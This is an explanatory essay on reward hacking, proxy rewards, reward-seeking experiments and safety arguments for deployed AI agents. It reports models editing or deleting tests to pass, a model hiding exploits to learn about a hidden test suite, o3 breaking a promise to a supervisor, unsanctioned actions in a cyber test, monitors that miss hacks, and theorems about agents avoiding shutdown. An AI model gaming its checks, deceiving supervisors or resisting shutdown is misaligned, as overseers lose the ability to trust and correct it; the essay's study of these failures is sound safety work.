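A hackable proxy can still be nearly perfect. Suppose the true reward is 3 points for fixing the bug and 2 for updating the documentation, and the proxy gives 3 and 1.9. An agent that used to update only the documentation could instead fix the bug 65 per cent of the time and do nothing else. Its proxy reward would rise from 1.9 to 1.95, and its true reward would fall from 2 to 1.95. This loss is small, and an agent that maximised the proxy would do both jobs, as its owner wants.

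The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do a lot of good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. The proxy would not reward this, but an agent trained to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across such a policy anyway. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

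In other cases, a small error in the proxy greatly reduces the true reward an agent gets. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a proxy that gives a little reward to something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent's owner values each completed project at 100 points and fundraising at nothing, but the proxy also gives 5 points for each day of fundraising. If it takes about 1,000 days after each project before the next can begin, completing projects earns about 0.1 points a day and endless fundraising earns 5, so an agent that maximises its average proxy reward never completes a project.

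Omitting something from the proxy can be worse still if the agent can trade it away. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an agent with limited resources whose proxy covers only some of the things its owner values. They prove that if optimisation converges, everything the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could give up more of it in exchange for more of what the proxy rewards.

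Suppose an agent divides 100 units of storage between a website's cache, which makes pages load faster, and its backups. The proxy reward is the natural logarithm of the cache's share, and the true reward is the proxy plus the natural logarithm of the backups' share.

| Cache | Backups | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
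| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

The last steps of optimisation barely improve the proxy but keep lowering the true reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true reward can fall without limit under certain conditions, including diminishing returns. Their result is narrower than the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, but that theorem shows only that some loss is possible.

### What new tools add

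A new tool adds policies without removing any, so it can make an unhackable proxy hackable but never the reverse. Suppose the coding agent gains write access to the project's tests, and the proxy counts a bug as fixed when all the tests pass. The agent can now delete the failing test, which earns 1 point on the proxy and, say, −4 on the true reward. The proxy was unhackable when the agent chose among four fixed policies, but it is now hackable because switching from doing nothing to deleting the test raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A real repair would earn no more on the proxy and is probably more work.

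An agent that can randomise could already hack the proxy, but the tool raises the possible loss. Before the tool was added, an agent that maximised the proxy had to fix the bug, which guaranteed at least 3 points of true value. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly argue that problems with proxies become more severe when models can act on their environment.

Some models have learned to interfere with their scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, trained on coding tasks and scored with unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. The paper also cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden test suite.

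Agents that plan ahead with a simulated environment face a related problem even if their reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the set of policies is large enough, an inaccurate simulation will nearly always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. For instance, a simulation in which nothing ever breaks might rank skipping a slow safety check above running it. Here, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee that the problem can be avoided. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan without risking more than a chosen amount of error.

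### When the agent can corrupt its own reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) models an agent that sees a reward signal instead of the true reward. The signal may be wrong in some situations, for example because a sensor is faulty or the agent has tampered with it. Suppose the signal reads 10 whenever the agent covers its camera. Covering the camera may really be worth 10, or it may only break the signal. The agent observes the same thing either way, so more of the same data cannot show which is true, as with Li and colleagues' two runs that leave the same record. If any reading could be wrong in any way, no agent can guarantee a good result.

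This limit can disappear if the agent gets feedback about a situation from several sources. If five sources report on the same situation and at most two are corrupt, at least three reports are correct, so the majority is right. In general, 2q + 1 sources are enough if at most q are corrupt. For the coding agent, the sources might be the test results, the version history and a reviewer who looks at the website. The majority is then guaranteed to be right only if at most one of the three is corrupt. An agent that can edit the tests, rewrite the history and write the report the reviewer reads can corrupt all three.

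Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses at random among all situations with readings above a threshold. If 1,000 situations pass the threshold and at most ten of them have corrupt readings, the agent picks a corrupt one at most 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always took the highest reading might pick a corrupt one every time. Choosing at random protects less well if new tools give the agent many more ways to produce false readings.

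### Correcting the proxy while the agent works

Skalse and colleagues' theorem is about a fixed proxy, but an owner who sees the agent delete a test can change the scoring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating a proxy over time can give better results than optimising a single incomplete one indefinitely.

The corrected proxy is still hackable over all randomised policies unless it is equivalent to the true reward, but an owner may need a much weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions about the feedback, that the corrected proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, a trusted reference policy and a new policy that is best under the corrected proxy. So if the new policy scores higher than the reference on the corrected proxy, it is at least as good under the true reward. This does not rule out hacks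 during optimisation or under a later policy.

Penalising every hack that a monitor detects during training may also teach the model hacks that the monitor cannot detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose letting the model learn from detected hacks, but only in a separate set of parameters that the developers remove after training. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacks, including ones that the monitor missed, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

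### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that the definition of an unhackable proxy is too restrictive to be useful. They start from a trusted policy, such as a model trained to imitate careful people, and require only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the agent perform worse than the trusted policy.

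They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

- Both gains are changes in average reward compared with the trusted policy. The unit is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy.
- r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. It must be above zero.
- χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the trusted one. For each action in each situation, take the change in how often it occurs, square it, and divide by how often it occurred under the trusted policy. Then add up the results.

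The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. The unrelated part can mislead the agent only if the new policy moves towards situations where that part is high, and the χ² divergence limits how far the policy can move.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the same rise in the proxy needs a χ² of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

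Taking rare actions more often uses up this allowance quickly. If the trusted policy takes an action in 1 per cent of cases and the new policy takes it in 11 per cent, this change alone brings χ² to about 1. If the new policy takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, as happens when an agent starts using a new tool, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, an owner would first have to collect examples of trusted people or systems using that tool.

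The owner also needs to know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, and so has to measure the true reward in at least a sample of cases, perhaps through thorough reviews. The owner can't use a correlation measured before the agent had the tool to judge how well the proxy works afterwards.

### Do trained models aim at the score?

The theorems show that harmful ways to raise a proxy reward exist. Only experiments can show whether training will find them, or whether a trained model will try to get a high score from whatever evaluates it.

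Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known boat-racing game agent, which went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race, was reward-hacking but had no concept of a reward to seek. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

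Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave alike as long as the grader and developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader disagreed with another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership or users. In one set of documents, the grader wanted one thing and the other authority wanted the opposite. The other set swapped their positions. The documents never described how models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

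The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the preference for the grader over each other authority increased, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

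Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
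|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a separate test on falsifying reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

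Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested the two models that had learned to edit test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style of loop was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 percentage points.

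The method passed a reasonable check. The researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority, and the method usually identified that authority, though it did poorly on the model trained to please users. However, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Olmo may be less inclined to seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needs careful adjustment and that a negative result on a new model may reflect a poor set-up.

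One possible reason for the increase in o3 is that aiming at the score works in almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

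A simplified calculation shows how training on more kinds of task can favour reward-seeking. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of whatever behaviour succeeded by 1.01, and that reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that suits only one kind of task. If all 1,000 rounds use that kind of task, both grow equally and reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. If the rounds are split evenly across ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit grows in only 100 rounds, while reward-seeking grows in all 1,000. Reward-seeking then gains on each habit by a factor of 1.01^900, or about 7,700, and ends up nearly eight times as common.

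This calculation assumes that habits do not carry over between tasks, which is not quite true of real models. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which even very rare reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough. This matters for tool-using agents because their training has to cover many tools and tasks. However, the prediction only describes a tendency, and the o3 experiment did not test it because it did not vary the diversity of training.

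### Verdicts

The results on trusted policies and on proxies corrected with feedback are guarantees, so the verdicts cover only the impossibility theorems.

| Theorem | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues: over all randomised policies, only trivial or equivalent pairs of rewards are unhackable | The agent gains tools | Holds, and the possible loss may grow |
| | The agent chooses from a fixed, finite menu of policies | Lapses for some proxies, but can begin again when a new tool adds to the menu |
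| | People correct the proxy while the agent works | Holds for each corrected proxy |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: optimisation drives whatever the proxy omits to its lowest level | Tools let the agent trade away things that it could not affect before | Begins |
| | The owner adds the missing things to the proxy in time | Lapses for those things |
| Everitt and colleagues: an agent cannot learn the true reward from a signal that may be corrupt anywhere | Tools let the agent alter its only reward signal | Begins |
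| | Several sources give feedback, and most of them are beyond the agent's reach | Lapses |
| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*: an inaccurate simulation ranks some policies in the wrong order | The agent plans with a simulation | Begins |

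## What can a safety argument for a deployed agent still claim?

The owner of an agent has to decide whether to use it, even though no test or proof can show that it will always do what they want. A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts: a claim, a scope (the systems, uses and period the claim covers), evidence, and the amount of risk the owner tolerates.

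In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument covered use of the two models inside and outside the company, plus future models that met certain conditions. Anthropic described the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible" rather than giving a number.

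Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the evidence should be stronger the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose this number for AI, which lacks aviation's long accident records, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. No finite set of tests can fully assure a general-purpose system, but Navaie points out that clinical trials make claims about drugs more reliable even though they cannot cover every patient.

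Tests can support a claim about a failure rate. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, and the trials resemble real use, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of less than one failure in a thousand uses therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and less than one in a million needs about 3 million.

### Which claims do the theorems rule out?

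| Theorem, and its verdict for agents | Claim that it rules out | Similar claim that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rice: begins for agents with unlimited time and memory | One checker correctly sorts every program into safe and unsafe. | This sandbox never lets a command change a file outside the project folder. |
| Amer and colleagues: holds for texts of any length | A guard blocks exactly the texts that an undecidable policy forbids. | This gate never lets the agent pay one recipient more than $100 a day. |
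| Santos-Grueiro: holds if new tests share the old cues | Good test results prove good behaviour in every other situation. | The agent fails less than once in a thousand uses that resemble the tests. |
| Li and colleagues: begins when tools act on things that the record only partly describes | The agent's logs always show whether it has kept its goal. | An authenticated identity shows that the agent updated the right service. |
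| Armstrong and Mindermann: holds | Behaviour alone reveals what a person values. | The agent has learned what the person values, if stated assumptions about their mistakes are true. |
| Skalse and colleagues: holds | Raising this imperfect proxy never lowers the true reward. | This policy is at least as good as a trusted one, given a known correlation and a small enough change in behaviour. |

Each claim in the last column is about one program, one rule or one rate, under stated conditions. Some, such as the sandbox claim, can still cover every input and have no time limit.

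Proofs about the software around a model can also show a limit on the harm from the model's mistakes. Suppose an agent can move money only through a gate that allows payments of up to $100 a day to each of 50 approved recipients. The agent can then lose at most $5,000 a day, even if its model is completely misaligned. To establish this limit, the owner needs evidence about the gate and the list of recipients, but none about the model's goals.

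### Does tolerating a small error help?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that impossibility results still apply when people accept a small risk. Two of Yao's arguments for this are mathematical. One is that the safe settings of a neural network take up no volume among all its possible settings, so training will almost never find one. The other is that checking whether a network is safe can take an infeasible amount of time. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the step from zero error to a small error fails in both arguments.

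Suppose a network has a single adjustable number between 0 and 1, and its error rate equals that number. Only 0 is perfectly safe, and a single point has no length. But the settings from 0 to 0.01 make up a hundredth of the range, and all of them have an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

Yao's general proof treats every setting with an error of at most ε as having an error of at most δ, where δ is smaller than ε. Only the reverse holds, because the looser limit admits more settings. Yao also assumes that the error rate changes continuously with the settings, which points to the opposite conclusion. If a perfectly safe setting exists in an ordinary parameter space, the settings close to it have small errors and together occupy a nonzero volume.

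This is consistent with Yao's own simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Such policies were rare, but training does not choose policies at random.

The argument about checking starts from a logical formula with k yes-or-no variables. Yao constructs a policy that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^k inputs, and no known method decides this quickly for every formula. A formula that is false for just one input gives an error rate of 1/2^k, so the proof works only if the tolerated error is smaller than 1/2^k.

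According to Yao, a limit of one error in a billion falls within this range for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, the range shrinks as the number of variables grows:

- With 30 or more variables, 1/2^k is less than one in a billion, so the proof does not cover that limit.
- With 29 or fewer variables, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

Deciding exactly whether a policy is within the limit may still be hard for larger systems. But if the error rate is above one in a billion, a tester who tries 3 billion random inputs has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, however many variables there are. Running that many tests is expensive, and the result applies to real use only if the random inputs resemble real ones.

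Yao has a better argument for considering worst cases. A capable system with the wrong goal might look for unusual situations to exploit, so its failures would not be random. This is a good reason not to rely on an average failure rate if a system might have such a goal, but it does not show that the system has one.

### Großmann's case against guarantees

Großmann reaches a similarly strong conclusion with a more careful argument, which makes three claims about alignment:

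- It is not well defined, because people's values differ and change, and AI systems may themselves change them.
- It is not solvable, in the sense that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use.
- It is not sufficient, because systems that are each aligned can still do harm together.

Großmann claims that alignment is not solvable, but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Most safety arguments concern such cases.

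A practical lesson of Großmann's discussion of definitions is that an agent's owner should write down the safety claim before deployment, so that later events can count against it. If nobody specifies the target in advance, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as "unintended" and therefore as misalignment. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an action on what people could have known at the time.

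The claim about sufficiency affects the scope of a safety argument and does not depend on an impossibility theorem. Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a set of written principles. Groups of agents built from these models achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, evidence about one agent working alone is clearly not enough to support a claim about a thousand agents working together.

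### One failure in a million, over a billion uses

Großmann also argues that a very low failure rate may not be enough, because rare failures add up. With one failure per million uses, a billion uses produce 1,000 failures on average. The total may be harder to predict if failures have a common cause, such as a faulty software update. The table compares two systems with the same average failure rate. In one, the uses come in 1,000 batches of a million, and each batch either works or fails as a whole.

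| | Each use fails independently | Each batch fails as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | One in a million per use | One in a million per batch |
| Average number of failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of no failures at all | Practically zero | 99.9% |
| What happens otherwise | Nearly always between 900 and 1,100 separate failures | Nearly always a million failures together |

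Which system is worse depends on the harm. A large company could probably correct 1,000 mistaken refunds over a year, but a million databases deleted on the same day might overwhelm everyone who could restore them. Shared failures are also harder to find by testing, because a million tests of one software version amount to a single trial of whether that version has a shared flaw.

In Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents, the rate depended heavily on which uses were counted. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found only the four known break-ins by Claude models, or one in 120 million. All four happened because one partner's tests were unintentionally connected to the internet. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access, had found three of the four, or one in 47,000.

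The rate was far higher in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off in this test, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But no one would have foreseen this rate from an average over hundreds of millions of other transcripts.

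Because rare failures add up, a safety argument therefore needs more than an average failure rate. A large deployment may still be acceptable, since most failures are not catastrophes. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error in a billion, would have a catastrophic failure about every 11.6 days. The arithmetic is right, but Yao counts every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in 10,000 were catastrophic, the average gap between catastrophes would be more than 300 years.

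A gate can also stop some failures before they do damage. Claude Code's auto mode has a miss rate of 17 per cent. If the gate missed these failures at the same rate, about 170 of 1,000 would get through.

Testing alone cannot support a claim about a catastrophe that must not happen even once. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1 per cent, the failure rate must be below about one in 100 billion. Showing this would take some 300 billion trials without a failure. The evidence must come from elsewhere, such as limits on what the agent can do or a proof about its design.

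### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024 to provide such proofs. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The resulting quantitative guarantee depends on the world model and the specification.

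Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries have a similar structure. The mathematical model of the processor and Linux is the world model, "exits normally" is the specification, and the proof checker is the verifier. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, because developers can decline to use any system they cannot verify. The remaining difficulty is making the world model and the specification accurate.

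Suppose a proof shows that the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The overall risk could then be slightly more than 1 per cent. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would hardly change this figure, so the owner would do better to check the world model.

World models are fairly reliable for a processor but much less so for open-ended work. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This seems harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. A world model built before the pathogen emerged could not have included it.

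### The honest-predictor argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right kind of training can make a system unlikely to develop hidden goals. Their proposed system estimates how likely statements are to be true, and it has two unusual features:

- Its training data separate facts from claims. If a web page says that a medicine works, the data record that this source made the claim. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, instead of learning to repeat what people write.
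- Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. It uses only a fixed dataset, so the Predictor gains nothing by influencing events.

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor whether releasing it would make a specified harm too much more likely. If so, the system withholds the answer. The remaining danger is a Predictor that underestimates harm so consistently that the guardrail lets a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on how likely training is to produce one:

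probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

- R is a share of dangerous Predictors. It is measured over randomly initialised Predictors, grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the highest share in any group.
- C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group.

As an illustration, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them for a real system.

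They expect R to be small because they consider only harms that require either many coordinated errors or very large errors. Suppose a harmful plan needs 40 false reassurances, and the Predictor gives each with an independent probability of one half. The chance of all 40 is about one in a trillion. But if a single flaw makes the Predictor overlook a whole type of harm, all 40 errors can occur together.

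The full argument rests on four assumptions: dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of training performance, training does not greatly favour them, no training signal depends on the effects of predictions, and nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result. The third is largely a design choice that outsiders could inspect. The first two are harder to check, especially for a large network.

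The guarantee also does not cover misuse, malicious instructions hidden in inputs, mistakes due to too little data or computation, or the safety of an agent built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues therefore offer a possible safety argument for one component, and the agent's owner would still need a separate argument for the rest.

Yao argues that safe systems are rare among all possible systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous ones are rare. Yao counts a system as unsafe if it produces even one unsafe output, while Bengio and colleagues require a coordinated pattern before they count it as dangerous. Neither count is enough to predict what training will produce, which Bengio and colleagues recognise by including C in their bound.

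### Do theorems prove that agents will seek power?

Some theorems seem to show that AI agents are dangerous by default. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns agents that prefer to keep their options open. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this theorem does not support the conclusions people draw from it.

In a small example of the theorem, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places, A or B. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them and entering the room in the other four. If the room had nine places and all ten rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and conjecture that such agents would tend to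 gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad raises three objections:

- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which could include saving whales. Money would help most people with their goals too, but few would rob a bank to get it.
- The result depends on how one counts the outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either this solves the problem, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case counting states does not predict its behaviour.
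- An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

These objections seem right about what the theorem proves. It counts reward functions, and that count doesn't measure how likely training is to produce any of them. But Thorstad examines only the 2021 theorem in detail, and expects the objections to extend to later versions without showing that they do.

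The critique does not show that agents are safe. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well enough to make extreme misalignment less likely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a sensible answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do during a long task with tools. Experiments such as those on reward-seeking in o3 are more informative because they test how training affects a particular model.

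### What a real safety argument rested on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a safety argument about models that might pursue harmful goals in high-stakes settings. Nearly all of its eight main claims are about what is likely. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and tests of the current models.

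Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

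None of the eight claims is about a theorem, and no heading in the report mentions an impossibility result. The report did not need one because it argues that particular models have a low probability of causing harm, and does not offer a guarantee about all models. The problems behind some of the theorems still appear as practical limitations. For example, the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes the extreme form of this problem.

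The terms of a review affect how much weight it deserves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this one, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, outside review of this kind seems uncommon. In a small pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim.

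An argument that depends on limited capabilities also weakens as models improve, so its scope has to include a date. In November, METR reviewed another part of the report, on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, this time with extensive non-public data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
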